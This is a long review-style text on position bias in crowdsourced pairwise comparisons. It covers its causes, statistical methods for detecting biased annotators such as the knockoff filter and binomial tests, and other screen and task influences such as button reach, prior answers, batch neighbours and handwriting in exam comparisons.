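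The experiment supports a causal effect, but its size is uncertain. The researchers left out trials in which the manipulation failed, which could exaggerate the effect, and the favoured line appeared first as well as being looked at for longer. If we nevertheless assume that people choose the item they see first 57% of the time, and that they see the left item first 65% of the time, the left item should get 0.65 × 57% + 0.35 × 43%, or about 52% of the choices, which matches the first experiment. This rough calculation shows why a strong habit of starting on the left may produce only a weak bias in a group's answers.

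### Looking after the decision

Some of the link between looking and choosing may arise because people decide first and then look at the item they have chosen while they press the key. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice*, tested two predictions of the attentional model on data from an experiment in which 39 hungry people chose between snacks. The model predicts that the last look should predict the choice better when both snacks are attractive, but it didn't. The model also predicts that when people choose the snack they had rated lower, they will have looked at it for especially long, but the data showed no clear sign of this.

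A model in which people look at their choice only after making it explained the link between the last look and the choice. It did not fully explain why people spend more time overall looking at the item they choose. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that looking probably both influences the decision and follows from it. A look that follows the decision can't cause a position bias, which makes some looking-time experiments harder to interpret. In *Looking Time Predicts Choice but Not Aesthetic Value*, for example, Isham and Geng (2013) found that looking time was more closely related to which of two objects people chose as more pleasing than to how pleasing they rated them.

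The first look is better evidence, because it comes before people know what both items are. In *Attention as foraging for information and value* (Manohar and Husain, 2013), 17 people chose between a gamble on the left of a screen and one on the right. The numbers were so small and faint that people had to look straight at them to read them, so which gamble they looked at first was essentially unrelated to the gambles' values. People were still strongly biased towards the gamble they had looked at first.

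*Monkeys exhibit human-like gaze biases in economic decisions* tested monkeys choosing between amounts of juice. Both options were hidden until the monkeys moved their eyes, so the better option could not have attracted the first look. The monkeys chose as if the option they saw first were worth about half a drop of juice more than it was. A habit of looking at one side first can therefore give that side an advantage, even if the habit has nothing to do with the items.

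### Reading direction and asymmetries of perception

People who read from left to right may also start on the left of a screen out of habit. *A leftward bias for the arrangement of consumer items* reviews this explanation and another, that the right half of the brain is more active in many visual judgements and draws attention to the left side of space.

Much of the evidence comes from showing people a picture and its mirror image, such as a face with an emotional expression on one side and a neutral one on the other. People tend to say the emotion is stronger in the version with the emotional side on the left. They have similar biases when they judge brightness, size and number. They evidently give more weight to the left side of what they see.

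People who read from right to left favoured the right in several tasks, which supports the role of reading. In one set of experiments, calorie counts influenced diners' orders more when placed on the left of the menu, and the effect reversed for Hebrew speakers. But reading can't be the whole explanation, because illiterate people also show a slight bias to the left, as do chicks and pigeons when they look for food. Biological biases can also favour the right, as they do in toads when they hunt. Reading and biology probably both contribute to the bias in humans.

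This research is less informative about choices between two separate items. People chose arrangements with the more attractive product on the left 72% of the time, but in a further experiment the arrangement had no effect on what people intended to buy. Seven studies by Romero and Biswas (2016), described in the same review, are a closer parallel to crowdsourced comparisons. People preferred a healthy food more strongly when it was to the left of an unhealthy one. This could reflect a general advantage for the left item, or something about how people think about healthy food.

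An asymmetry of perception could make a photograph look slightly sharper or larger on the left than on the right. This would shift the perceived difference D by a fixed amount, which would affect the answers in the same way as a shifted boundary and would rarely matter when one photograph was much better. Reading order could do more damage. A worker who starts on the left may decide before looking at the right-hand item. If the items are long texts and the left one seems good enough, the worker may choose it however much better the other is.

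Handedness could favour the right instead. Borghi, Shaki and Fischer (2022), in *Abstract concepts*, mention research in which right-handers treated the right as their good side and left-handers the left. In an experiment from *Sensorimotor faculties bias choice behavior*, people pressed a left or right key to say which ear had heard more clicks. When there was no sound and they could press either key, right-handers tended to press the right key and left-handers the left. When there was a sound, they favoured the right key, but this bias reversed when the researchers swapped the meaning of the keys, so it seems to have followed what people heard rather than their preferred hand.

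### Which data would tell the causes apart

The easiest test to run compares close pairs with easy ones, showing each pair in both arrangements. Suppose a worker clicks left without looking in one task out of ten and is otherwise unbiased. Over both arrangements, this worker chooses the left item 55% of the time, however easy the pairs are. The worker who guesses left when undecided chooses the left item 58% of the time when the items are equal, 53% when one leads by 2, and 51% when one leads by 3.

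Offering an "undecided" answer and reversing the question can both help distinguish the causes whose effects fade for easy pairs. To reverse the question, a study could ask which photograph is blurrier instead of which is sharper. If the left photograph looks sharper because of its position, people should now choose the right one more often. A preference for the left button would not reverse. An advantage from attention would not reverse either in the model of Tavares and colleagues, because an item's quality in that model means how well it fits the question.

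| Cause of a bias to the left | Left's advantage in easy pairs | Equal items with an "undecided" answer | Equal items with the question reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided guessing | Nearly disappears | Left and right equal | Left favoured |
| Shifted boundaries | Nearly disappears | Left favoured | Left favoured |
| Left item looks better | Nearly disappears | Left favoured | Right favoured |
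| More attention to the left item | Shrinks | Left favoured | Left favoured |
| Clicking left without looking | Stays the same | Left favoured | Left favoured |

Shifted boundaries and attention produce the same pattern in the last two columns. To separate them, researchers have to track people's eyes or control what they see first. Response times may also help. If the tally in a drift-diffusion model starts slightly closer to one choice, this head start should matter most in quick answers, because there is less time for evidence to overcome it. *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination* found less bias in slower answers, using data from 43 people in a laboratory and 636 on Mechanical Turk. But it studied biases from expectation and surrounding images, so whether position bias also shrinks in slower answers remains to be tested.

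## How many crowdworkers show a position bias, and how are they found?

*False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016), by Qianqian Xu and three colleagues, used a statistical method to look for biased workers. In three of its tasks, the method flagged between 2% and 18% of workers as favouring one side. These figures don't give a general rate, because the result depends on the task and on how many answers each person gave. A worker who always clicks left is easy to detect after about 15 answers, but one who clicks left 55% of the time will usually go undetected even after 200.

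### Always, or only when in doubt

Xu and colleagues describe two kinds of biased worker. Some people, or programs posing as people, click the same side every time without looking, to collect their pay quickly. Others judge clear pairs normally but click a favourite side when a pair confuses them or they get tired.

Anyone who reads the answers can spot a worker who always clicks the same side. Workers who default to one side only occasionally are harder to find, because most of their answers are honest and the rest look like ordinary mistakes.

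Workers' motives for favouring one position are partly a guess, since click counts don't reveal them. In the experiment by Lebovich and colleagues, the Mechanical Turk workers who favoured "up" or "down" mostly kept their preferences for months, which neither tiredness nor a wish for quick money explains well.

### A separate bias for each worker

Xu and colleagues record an answer as 1 if the worker chose the left item and −1 if the worker chose the right one. When worker w sees item i on the left and item j on the right, their model is

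answer = s_i − s_j + b_w + noise.

The scores s_i and s_j represent the quality of the items, as in the Bradley-Terry model, but on a different scale. A score difference of 0.2 means the answers average 0.2, so 60% of them favour the left item. b_w is the worker's position bias, which is positive if the worker leans left and negative if the worker leans right. With randomised sides, a worker who always clicks left gets an estimated bias close to 1, and one who clicks left 60% of the time gets about 0.2.

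The estimate of a worker's bias adjusts for any difference in quality between the left and right items. Suppose a worker chose the left item in 30 of 40 comparisons. If each left choice counts as 1 and each right choice as −1, the worker's average answer is 0.5. If the left items' scores were on average 0.1 higher than the right items', that difference accounts for 0.1 of the average, and the estimated bias is the remaining 0.4.

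The model adds the same bias, b_w, to every answer a worker gives. This doesn't exactly fit workers who always click left, because they ignore the scores, or workers who favor the left only when unsure, because they have no bias on easy pairs. For the second group, b_w is an average that depends on how many difficult pairs each worker saw.

If every worker's bias were estimated without restriction, nearly everyone would appear biased, because hardly anybody's clicks split exactly as the scores predict. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that most workers' true bias is zero. Their procedure starts with every bias set to zero and a heavy penalty on any other value. As the penalty falls, the biases become nonzero one after another, starting with the workers whose clicks fit the scores worst. They used two versions, the widely used LASSO and a variant that avoids LASSO's tendency to underestimate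 the biases it finds. Both gave the same results on the real data.

The assumption that most people have no bias is doubtful. In the experiment by Lebovich and colleagues, 69% of the workers significantly favoured one answer when neither was right. Such a preference can be barely visible in an ordinary task. If a worker clicks left 75% of the time when a pair is too close to call, and one pair in five is that close, the worker clicks left only 55% of the time overall. It is therefore safer to say that the procedure finds workers with a noticeable bias than that it separates biased workers from unbiased ones.

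### Decoys that limit false accusations

As the penalty keeps falling, the procedure gives a bias to more and more workers whose clicks were lopsided only by chance, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Xu and colleagues adapted a method called the knockoff filter, which works as follows:

1. In the model, each worker has a column of numbers that marks which answers that worker gave. The computer builds a decoy for each of these columns. The decoy has the same statistical relationship to the items and to the other workers' columns, but it doesn't correspond to anyone's real behaviour.
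2. The computer runs the procedure with the real columns and the decoys together, and notes when each one first gets a nonzero bias.
3. For an unbiased worker, the real column and its decoy are equally likely to come first. For a strongly biased worker, the real column almost always comes first, and early.
4. The computer chooses a cut-off and looks only at what came before it. The number of decoys that beat their workers is an estimate of how many unbiased workers beat their decoys by luck. The computer moves the cut-off as late as it can while the decoys' wins amount to no more than 10% of the workers' wins, and then flags the workers who won.

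If the method flags 36 workers, for example, at most three decoys can have won, because four would be more than 10%.

The expected share of false accusations stays near 10% when the method flags many workers, but the guarantee is weaker when it flags few. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of false accusations, divided by ten more than the number of flagged workers, is at most 10% on average. With 36 flagged workers, this would allow between four and five false accusations. With six, it would allow 1.6, more than a quarter of those flagged.

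A stricter version of the filter counts one extra decoy win and does hold the expected share of wrongly flagged workers among those flagged to 10%. But *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) points out that, at the 10% level, this version flags either nobody or at least ten workers. Xu and colleagues flagged only six workers in one of their tasks, so they must have used the looser version there. If nobody in a task is biased, the looser version still flags at least one person about half the time, though it flags six or more only about one time in 50.

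The proof also assumes that the noise behaves the same way for every answer. This can't be exactly true when the only possible answers are 1 and −1, since answers about an easy pair vary less than answers about a close one. A simulation is therefore a useful check. Xu and colleagues simulated 150 workers, 50 of them biased, with every worker judging all 120 pairs of 16 items. Across settings, false accusations averaged between 9.5% and 12.6% of all accusations, and the method found at least 48 of the 50 biased workers on average.

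The second result seems too good, probably because the simulated bias was stronger than the description suggests. In the mildest setting, position affected the biased workers' judgement in 10% of their answers. If this means that they clicked left without looking in one task out of ten, they would choose left about 66 times out of 120, and about one unbiased worker in six would do so at least as often. No method could reliably distinguish the two groups with only 120 answers per worker. Detection was also almost as accurate when the other workers' error rate rose from 10% to 40%.

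### Flagged workers in four real tasks

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to people's answers. On the platform ChinaCrowds, volunteers looked at pairs of faces and chose the older person. On CrowdFlower, workers chose the text that was harder to read. On All Our Ideas, people from several countries chose the university they would rather attend. The results were:

| Task | People | Answers | Flagged | Flagged people who always chose one side |
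|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of faces | 94 | 14,011 | 17 (18%) | 3 |
| Reading difficulty | 346 | 8,000 | 6 (2%) | 2 |
| Universities | 340 | 8,823 | 36 (11%) | 18 |

The rate for reading difficulty hardly supports Xu and colleagues' description of position bias as "ubiquitous" in crowdsourced ranking, and they themselves take that rate as a sign of good work. The rates are also not directly comparable. The people who judged faces gave an average of 149 answers each, compared with 23 for texts and 26 for universities, so a bias of the same size was much easier to find among them. The numbers of answers for texts and universities were similar, so they can't explain the gap between those two rates.

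Money can't be the whole explanation either, since the highest rate came from volunteers. Most of the people flagged for faces strongly favoured one side but did not click it every time. One chose left 191 times and right nine times, and another chose left 90 times and right 270 times. Eleven of the 17 favoured the left and six the right.

The share of answers that come from biased people matters more for a ranking than the share of people who are biased, and the two can differ greatly. By adding up the published counts, we find that the 36 people flagged for universities gave 2,008 answers. This was 23% of the total, more than their share of the people, and one of them gave 577. For faces, the flagged people made up 18% of the people but gave 12% of the answers. Xu and colleagues found that correcting for the flagged people changed the order of some faces of similar age.

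An unusual cause of bias in their fourth task was that the left button was selected by default, so people could submit an answer without choosing anything. In this task, 342 people compared 15 original photographs with distorted versions of them, giving 52,043 answers. For one of the photographs, the method flagged 20 people, all of whom favoured the left. Thirteen of them had chosen the left every time, in up to 96 comparisons. The researchers discovered the default selection when they went back to the platform.

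A default like this is a position feature, but it is different from a preference for the left. The 13 people may have had no preference for either side and may have been just as ready to submit "right" if that had been the default. In the other three tasks, 16 of the 23 flagged people who always chose one side chose the left. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 11. So when many workers give only left answers, it makes sense to check the form before accusing them.

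### Why the share of left clicks is not enough

Xu and colleagues object to flagging workers whose share of left clicks is above or below some limit, because biased and normal workers overlap on this measure. In the reading task, two workers clicked left all six times, but the method flagged only one of them. The flagged worker agreed with the overall ranking in three answers, the average expected from guessing. The other agreed in five. For that worker, the harder text was apparently on the left most of the time, so clicking left was usually correct.

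The example shows how the method differs from a limit on the share of left answers, but it isn't strong evidence that the method judged these two workers correctly. The worker who wasn't flagged could have been careless, since with randomised sides, someone who clicks left without looking will agree with the ranking at least five times out of six about 11% of the time. The flagged worker could have been careful but unlucky, because a careful worker who normally agrees with the ranking in three answers out of four will agree in three or fewer out of six about 17% of the time.

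A fixed limit also ignores how many answers a person gave. A rule that flags everyone with at least 80% of their answers on one side would catch both of these workers on the basis of six clicks. It would miss the person who chose left 90 times and right 270 times, although chance would almost never produce such a split.

### What a simple test can detect

A binomial test takes the number of answers into account. With randomised sides, an unbiased worker clicks left half the time on average. The test calculates how often such a worker would produce a split at least as lopsided as the actual worker's. By convention, the result is significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time.

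The chance of detecting a biased worker depends on the size of the bias and the number of answers:

| Worker's true share of left clicks | 10 answers | 40 answers | 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (false alarm) | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 55% | 3% | 8% | 26% |
| 60% | 5% | 21% | 79% |
| 70% | 15% | 70% | over 99% |
| 80% | 38% | 98% | over 99% |
| 90% | 74% | over 99% | over 99% |

With ten answers, at least nine must be on the same side for a significant result. The test therefore reliably detects only workers who almost always choose the same side, and more often than not it misses a worker who clicks left 80% of the time. With 40 answers, at least 27 must be on the same side. With 200 answers, 115 are enough, but in about three cases out of four the test still misses a worker who clicks left 55% of the time.

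Testing many workers also produces false positives. If 346 unbiased workers gave 23 answers each, about 12 of them would have a significant result by chance, twice as many as the knockoff filter flagged in the reading task. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of workers tested. With 346 workers, someone who always clicks the same side must then give at least 14 answers to get a significant result.

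We can apply both versions of the test to the people whom Xu and colleagues flagged. Of the 17 flagged for faces, 15 have a significant result on the ordinary test and 13 on the test corrected for the number of people. Of the 36 flagged for universities, 29 have a significant result on the ordinary test and 19 on the corrected one. Of the six flagged for reading difficulty, five have a significant result on the ordinary test and none on the corrected one. Those with a significant result on the corrected test make up about 14% of the people who judged faces, 6% of those who judged universities, and none of those who judged texts. The true numbers could be higher, because the published tables list only the people whom the method flagged.

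The binomial test can make an honest worker look biased if the better item happened to be on the left in most of that worker's tasks. This apparently happened to the worker who clicked left six times and was not flagged. The test's false-alarm rate already allows for such chance, but the knockoff method can correct for some of it by using the items' approximate scores.

### People flagged after one click

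In the university results, the method flagged one person who clicked left only once, one who clicked right twice, and one who clicked right three times. So few answers are weak evidence of bias. Anyone who answers a single question will have chosen one side every time, and an unbiased worker who answers two questions will choose the same side for both half the time. With three questions, this happens a quarter of the time.

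A single answer isn't enough to tell whether a worker has a position bias, even when the universities' scores are known. Whatever the scores are, some value of the worker's bias makes the model fit that answer perfectly. If the worker chose the left university although most people preferred the right one, the cause could be position bias, a slip or an unusual taste.

The simulation doesn't support these three accusations, because every simulated worker gave 120 answers. The mathematical guarantee doesn't support them individually either. It requires a minimum number of answers in total, and the university data had more than nine times that many, but it sets no minimum per person. It also limits only the average share of false accusations in the whole list, so these three could be false.

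Flagging such people does little harm to a ranking, since they gave only six of the 8,823 answers. It would be harder to justify refusing to pay them or counting them as biased when estimating how common position bias is. A researcher who wants to judge individuals can set a minimum number of answers and leave everyone below it unclassified.

Workers with unusual tastes can also be mistaken for biased ones. Someone who prefers small universities may often disagree with the overall ranking, and in a short series of answers the disagreements may fall mostly on one side. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) tries to address this with a model that estimates each worker's personal ranking as well as a side bias. Bugakova and colleagues object that discarding all of a flagged worker's answers wastes the good ones from people who are biased only when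 confused or tired.

### Identical pairs and control questions

The most direct way to look for position bias is to show people two identical items. *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024) describes a Mechanical Turk study that included such pairs. The workers clearly favoured the answer "right". The researchers then removed every batch with less than 70% correct answers on control questions, which paired an original image with its most distorted version. In the remaining batches, "left" and "right" were equally common.

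This result suggests that careless workers caused the lean. A worker who always picks the right-hand item will answer only about half of the control questions correctly if the sides are random, so the 70% rule should catch most such workers. Workers in this study could also answer "not sure", which gave honest people an alternative to guessing. But equal totals after the removal don't prove that every remaining worker was unbiased.

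Control questions are good at catching workers who don't look at the items, but they are deliberately easy, so they can't identify workers who favour one side only when in doubt. Control questions help to explain why Pavlichenko and Ustalov's workers chose left and right almost equally often when comparing faces. Every page included one, and if one mistake was enough to block a worker, only one in 32 of those who always clicked the same side would have got past five pages.

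Careful people can show position bias too. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (White and Peek, 2025), 30 paid reviewers compared Hubble Space Telescope images through Mechanical Turk, giving almost 850,000 reviews. The reviewers lived near the researchers' institute in Baltimore, attended training sessions, and could ask questions about the science. Each page showed a reference image on the left and several other images in random order, and reviewers picked the ones most similar to the reference.

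The reviewers favoured images placed close to the reference, most strongly in the last round, where they chose among only three images that were often very similar. White and Peek suspect that this happens when reviewers think no image matches better than the others, which would make it a result of doubt rather than inattention. They consider its effect on their results small. The images closest to the reference were also furthest left, so the study can't distinguish a preference for closeness from a preference for the left. Reviewers also chose among at least three images at a time, so the size of the effect may differ for pairs.

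### When the totals are even

Recent studies that report left and right totals often find no overall lean. Two of them had people compare answers from AI systems. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no significant preference for the first or second answer among 300 workers, and *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) reports a split of 49.8% to 50.2% over 456 ratings. As with the face comparisons, balanced totals don't show how many individuals are biased.

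Position bias may not show up in pooled totals, and tests of individual workers often can't detect it either. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, each worker judged only ten pairs. If half of 300 such workers clicked left 60% of the time and the other half clicked right 60% of the time, the total left and right clicks would be about even. A binomial test on any one worker's choices would have only a 5% chance of detecting that worker's bias.

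Researchers could still detect bias in such a group from how much the workers' counts of left clicks vary. For unbiased workers, the number of left clicks in ten answers has a variance of 2.5. In the example, the variance would be 3.4, because more workers would have unusually many or few left clicks. With 300 workers, chance would almost never produce a difference that large. This comparison estimates how widely biases differ but doesn't identify the biased workers. It requires only each worker's count of left and right clicks.

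A rate measured once may also change over time. Buchholz and Latorre (2011), in *Crowdsourcing preference tests, and how to detect cheating*, ran 127 crowdsourced tests in which people compared samples of synthetic speech. They found that at least one type of cheating became more common over time if they did nothing about it. In a long project, a check of the first few hundred workers could therefore underestimate the rate among later ones.

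Researchers who test new ranking methods often simulate one-sided workers instead of counting real ones. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) added simulated workers to real data. These workers systematically favoured one side and made up as much as 44% of all workers. In the data of Xu and colleagues, people who gave at least 14 answers and always chose the same side made up 3% of those who judged faces, 4% of those who judged universities, and none of those who judged texts. The heaviest simulations therefore test a method on an extreme case, while the lighter ones, with about 9% simulated workers, are closer to what these three tasks contained.

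## Which other features of the screen or the task shift choices?

Besides an item's side, irrelevant influences on workers' choices include how far they have to reach for a button, what they answered a moment ago, what else is on the page and how an item looks. Swapping sides can separate the effect of reach from quality because reach depends on position, but it doesn't help with looks, which stay with the item. Earlier answers and neighbouring items affect choices through what the worker has just done or seen. To spread these effects evenly, the person who sets the task may have to change the order or grouping of the tasks as well as the sides.

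### A nearer button

In *Reaching Distance Influences Perceptual Decisions*, Assarioti, van Beers and colleagues (2025) had students stand at a large touchscreen and answer by sliding a stylus from a starting point to a button on the left or right. One button was 15.4 cm away and the other 38.5 cm, and a computer randomly chose which side had the nearer button on each trial. In one task, the students judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. In the other, they chose the more upright of two striped patches, an ordinary pairwise comparison.

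In the motion task, 20 of the 22 people analysed leaned towards the nearer button, as did all 23 in the comparison of patches. The published averages imply that when the patches were equally upright, people chose the right one about 40% of the time if its button was nearer and 23% if it was farther away. Both figures are below half because people also leaned to the left in this task, whichever button was nearer. Almost the same group leaned slightly to the right in the motion task, so the direction of a position bias can change with the task even when the buttons stay the same.

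Pressing the nearer button saved people only about a quarter of a second. The bias toward it was about as large in a follow-up experiment that offered an "I don't know" button, so people were not simply pressing the nearer button when they had no idea. The bias mostly disappeared when the buttons came into view only after the hand had started to move.

Other experiments on effort have produced conflicting results. According to Assarioti and colleagues, Manzone and Welsh found no bias when a stretchy band made it harder to move in one direction and participants knew about it. Hagura, Haggard and Diedrichsen secretly made one response harder, and participants kept avoiding it even when they later answered aloud. If that result holds for crowdworkers, a badly placed button could keep influencing their answers for a while after the layout is fixed.

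Few crowdsourcing pages place one button more than twice as far away as the other. But a mouse pointer stays where the worker last clicked, so the nearer button may often be the one they just used. On a phone, one button may be closer to the thumb. In either case, the item whose button is easier to reach has an advantage, as does an item whose button is selected by default.

### The previous answer

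People's previous answers can influence their next one even when the buttons are equally easy to press. In *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, Jones, Moore and colleagues (2015) played 30 listeners 500 pairs of identical tones and asked which tone was higher or louder. The computer randomly told them "correct" or "incorrect".

The group had no overall preference for the first or second tone. But for 19 of the 30 listeners, the previous answer and its feedback helped to predict the next answer. Listeners tended to repeat an answer after "correct" and switch after "incorrect". The tendency to repeat grew stronger after two or three identical answers that the computer had marked correct. The previous answer and its feedback explained an average of 3.3% of the variation in answers. A habit of repeating the last answer about 59% of the time, instead of half, would explain the same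 amount.

Practice weakened the influence of earlier answers but didn't remove it. In a further experiment, 10 people compared tones that really differed in pitch, over several thousand trials, and the influence was much weaker in the second half. Jones and colleagues found it even for differences that should have been easy to hear, so it isn't limited to close pairs, whereas lopsided guessing would be.

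This exact pattern may not occur in a crowdsourced comparison if workers aren't told whether their answers are correct. But Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found links between successive answers in three crowdsourced datasets. Giving an item one label could make workers either more or less likely to give the next item the same label.

A habit of repeating the last click can consistently favor one item if every worker gets the same list of pairs with the same left-right placement. For example, if a close pair always follows an easy one whose better item is on the left, most workers will have just clicked left, so the habit will help the left item of the close pair every time. If the sides are random, the habit helps both items equally often and acts like random error. A worker who blindly repeats the last click in one task out of ten, and otherwise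 chooses the better item 75% of the time, then chooses it 72.5% of the time overall.

### Earlier items

The items a worker has already seen can also affect later judgments. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, studied how workers for Microsoft's search engine Bing graded web pages on a five-point scale. The pages came in random order, so the first grade of a session should not have predicted later ones. Yet workers who began with "bad" were 9% more likely than usual to give "bad" again, and those who began with "perfect" were 47% more likely to give "perfect" again. The effect lasted for about ten pages.

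Earlier experiments found that people's later grades can move either toward their first grade or away from it. Thomas and colleagues describe one experiment in which workers who first saw 20 good documents graded the next ones more harshly. Thomas and colleagues suggest that people stay near their first grade when differences between documents are hard to notice, and move away from it when the differences are obvious.

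Changes in a worker's strictness should largely cancel out in comparisons, because they affect both items in a pair. The same applies to the time of day. In the worst hour of the night, Bing's workers gave grades almost four points below average on a 100-point scale, but in a comparison the same tired worker judges both items.

Familiarity doesn't cancel out in this way. Each time Bing's workers met another page from the same website, they scored it about half a point higher, so the fifth page scored about two points more than the first. In a comparison, a familiar item may have an advantage over a new one, and the same item usually appears in many pairs. If every item appears equally often and in random order, the advantage should even out. But some systems save money by showing the leading items more often. Familiarity could then keep helping those items, and switching their sides would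 not reveal it.

### Neighbours on the page

Workers often judge several items on one page, and their judgment of one item can depend on the others. Zhuang and Young (2015), in *Leveraging In-Batch Annotation Bias for Crowdsourced Active Learning*, asked crowdworkers to mark inappropriate comments on LinkedIn, in batches of up to five. One comment was little more than a link to a video. Workers accepted it when most of the other comments in the batch also contained links, but marked it as inappropriate when it was the only one with a link.

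Zhuang and Young put the same comment into batches with different numbers of other inappropriate comments. Workers were less likely to recognise an inappropriate comment when the batch contained at least one other. They were also more likely to mark an acceptable comment as inappropriate when the batch contained at least two inappropriate ones. Zhuang and Young suggest that workers expect inappropriate comments to be rare and hesitate to mark many in one batch. That would explain why workers missed inappropriate comments, but not why they wrongly marked acceptable ones.

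Collecting more answers can't correct this kind of error if everyone sees the same batch. *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches* points out that users of such data usually assume workers judge the items in a batch independently. The LinkedIn workers labelled comments one by one, so the effect on a page of pairs may be different, but the remedy, giving each worker a different mix of neighbours, would be similar.

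A third item can also change which of two others people prefer. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) had workers rank three documents by relevance to a topic. One was relevant and another was not. When the third was unrelated to both, 12% of workers put the irrelevant document first. This share rose to 35% when the third was a similar but worse version of the irrelevant document, evidently because the comparison made the irrelevant document look better.

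A screen with only two items can't include such a decoy. But some researchers have people rank three or four items at once and then break each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four items yields six pairs, which the researchers analyze like separate comparisons even though the other two items were in view.

### Handwriting, tidiness, spelling and blanks

The most thorough experiment here on how an item's appearance affects comparisons used school exam papers. In *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, Chambers and Cunningham (2022) tested whether examiners who compare whole papers are swayed by features that earn no marks. They divided 40 papers from a physical education exam for 16-year-olds into four groups of ten, one for each feature.

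For three of the groups, volunteers copied out each paper twice in the same handwriting. One copy was faithful. In the other they made one type of change, depending on the group: they omitted crossings-out and stray insertions, improved the spelling, punctuation and grammar, or replaced wrong answers with blanks. For the fourth group, they rewrote hard-to-read papers in clearer handwriting and changed nothing else.

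Ten experienced examiners ranked packs of four papers from best to worst. Each examiner saw only one version of any altered paper, mixed with 40 papers from the year before. The researchers turned the rankings into scores with an extension of the Bradley-Terry model and compared the two versions:

| Change to the paper | Effect on score | Approximate marks out of 60 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidier appearance | +0.19 | +1.0 | 0.78 |
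| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +0.25 | +1.3 | 0.44 |
| Clearer handwriting | +0.93 | +4.7 | 0.054 |
| Blanks instead of wrong answers | −1.04 | −5.2 | 0.026 |

Blanks clearly counted against a paper, although a blank and a wrong answer both earn zero marks. The score difference was 1.04, which means a version with wrong answers would win about 74% of comparisons against an otherwise identical version with blanks. The effect of handwriting was almost as large and was strongest among the weaker papers, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

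Chambers and Cunningham used ten papers per feature, too few to establish their conclusion that tidiness and spelling did not seem to affect the decisions. The 95% confidence interval for tidiness runs from about −1.3 to +1.7, so tidiness could have a larger effect than blanks. The interval for spelling reaches +0.95, about the size of the handwriting effect.

*The effect of manipulating features of examinees' scripts on their perceived quality* (Bramley, 2012) reports an earlier experiment in which six chemistry examiners ranked two versions of 40 papers. Papers with blanks again did about two marks worse than papers with wrong answers, so the physical education result is unlikely to be due to chance. Better English gained about one mark in both experiments, so a small effect of spelling remains plausible, although the gain in chemistry was not quite significant.

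The examiners' own comments would not have shown whether blanks or untidiness affected their judgements. Two of Bramley's six judges said that blanks make a worse impression than wrong answers, and two said the opposite. In the later study, half of the examiners remarked on crossings-out or other untidiness while they worked, but the rankings showed no clear sign that untidiness had an effect.

All four are features of the items being compared, and the researchers could isolate their effects only because they made a second version of every paper. Without the second versions, these effects would look like differences in quality. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, by Draws, Rieger and colleagues, likewise warns that biases of this sort go unnoticed unless someone looks for them.

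### From examiners to crowdworkers

These judges knew the subject and the marking rules, and many crowdworkers know neither. Crowdworkers probably rely more on what they can see at a glance, but the evidence for this is indirect.

In a study from Bing, a thousand untrained workers compared two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a garish green background, which made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. Experienced workers compared about 5,000 other pairs of pages, and being on the left increased a page's share by only about 2%. Thomas and colleagues attributed the difference to experience. The two groups also saw different pairs, but that would normally have made position matter less to the untrained workers, because most people clearly preferred the white page.

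Crowdworkers also react to missing information much as the examiners did. Eickhoff added three fields to each document: its age, its length and a meaningless random number. Workers called 59% of the documents relevant when the fields were filled in, but only 44% when they were marked "unknown", although workers could read the full text. In another test, when workers could see how their colleagues had voted on each document, their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. Both influences are tied to the item, but the task designer added them to the screen and can remove them.

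Knowledge of the subject may protect people from some of these influences. In *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024), users who knew less about a topic tended to give higher ratings to the document that a decoy made look better. But expertise can also teach people to rely on surface features. Elliott, in *What does a good one look like?*, found that examiners of English papers treated length and an "adult" style as typical of a good paper. A crowdworker who has never marked an essay may not have these expectations. The examiners' results therefore show which features to test among crowdworkers, but the effects may be larger or smaller in that group.

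### When is a feature irrelevant?

Whether spelling is irrelevant depends on what the judge is asked to assess. Some school exams award marks for it. Chambers and Cunningham chose physical education because that exam did not, so an examiner who rewarded good spelling there was making a mistake. When crowdworkers compare two essays, spelling should not count if they are asked which has the stronger argument, but if they are asked only "Which is better?", nobody can say that choosing the better-spelled one is biased.

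Even then, it can be hard to tell whether an influence is irrelevant. Some of the chemistry examiners pointed out that poor English can hide what a candidate knows. Handwriting raises the same difficulty, since an examiner who can't read an answer can't tell whether it is correct. It is reasonable to prefer a readable answer to an illegible one, but not to prefer a paper because its writing is pretty. One of the physical education examiners admitted that neat writing can make a marker more favourable. The experiment can't separate the effect of legibility from that of appearance, because clearer copies were easier to read as well as more pleasant to look at.

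The marking rules treat blanks like wrong answers, which is also disputable, because a wrong answer can show that the candidate half understood the question. An examiner judging the whole performance may take that into account, and so use information that the marks leave out.

In Bramley's experiment, some of the altered papers had the same total mark as their twins but earned more of it on questions that an expert had picked out as "good chemistry". Examiners ranked these papers higher, by the equivalent of 1.6 marks, and all six agreed that such questions influenced them. This is an error under the marking rules, which count every mark equally, but the examiners' judgments may reflect what makes a good chemist better than the rules do.

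Agreement among judges doesn't resolve such disputes, because judges can share a bias. The chemistry examiners produced highly consistent rankings but still penalised blanks. Someone has to decide what a ranking should measure before calling an influence irrelevant. The same question comes up when people compare answers from AI systems, where length and formatting may be padding or may help make an answer useful.

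## What does an uncorrected bias do to the ranking?

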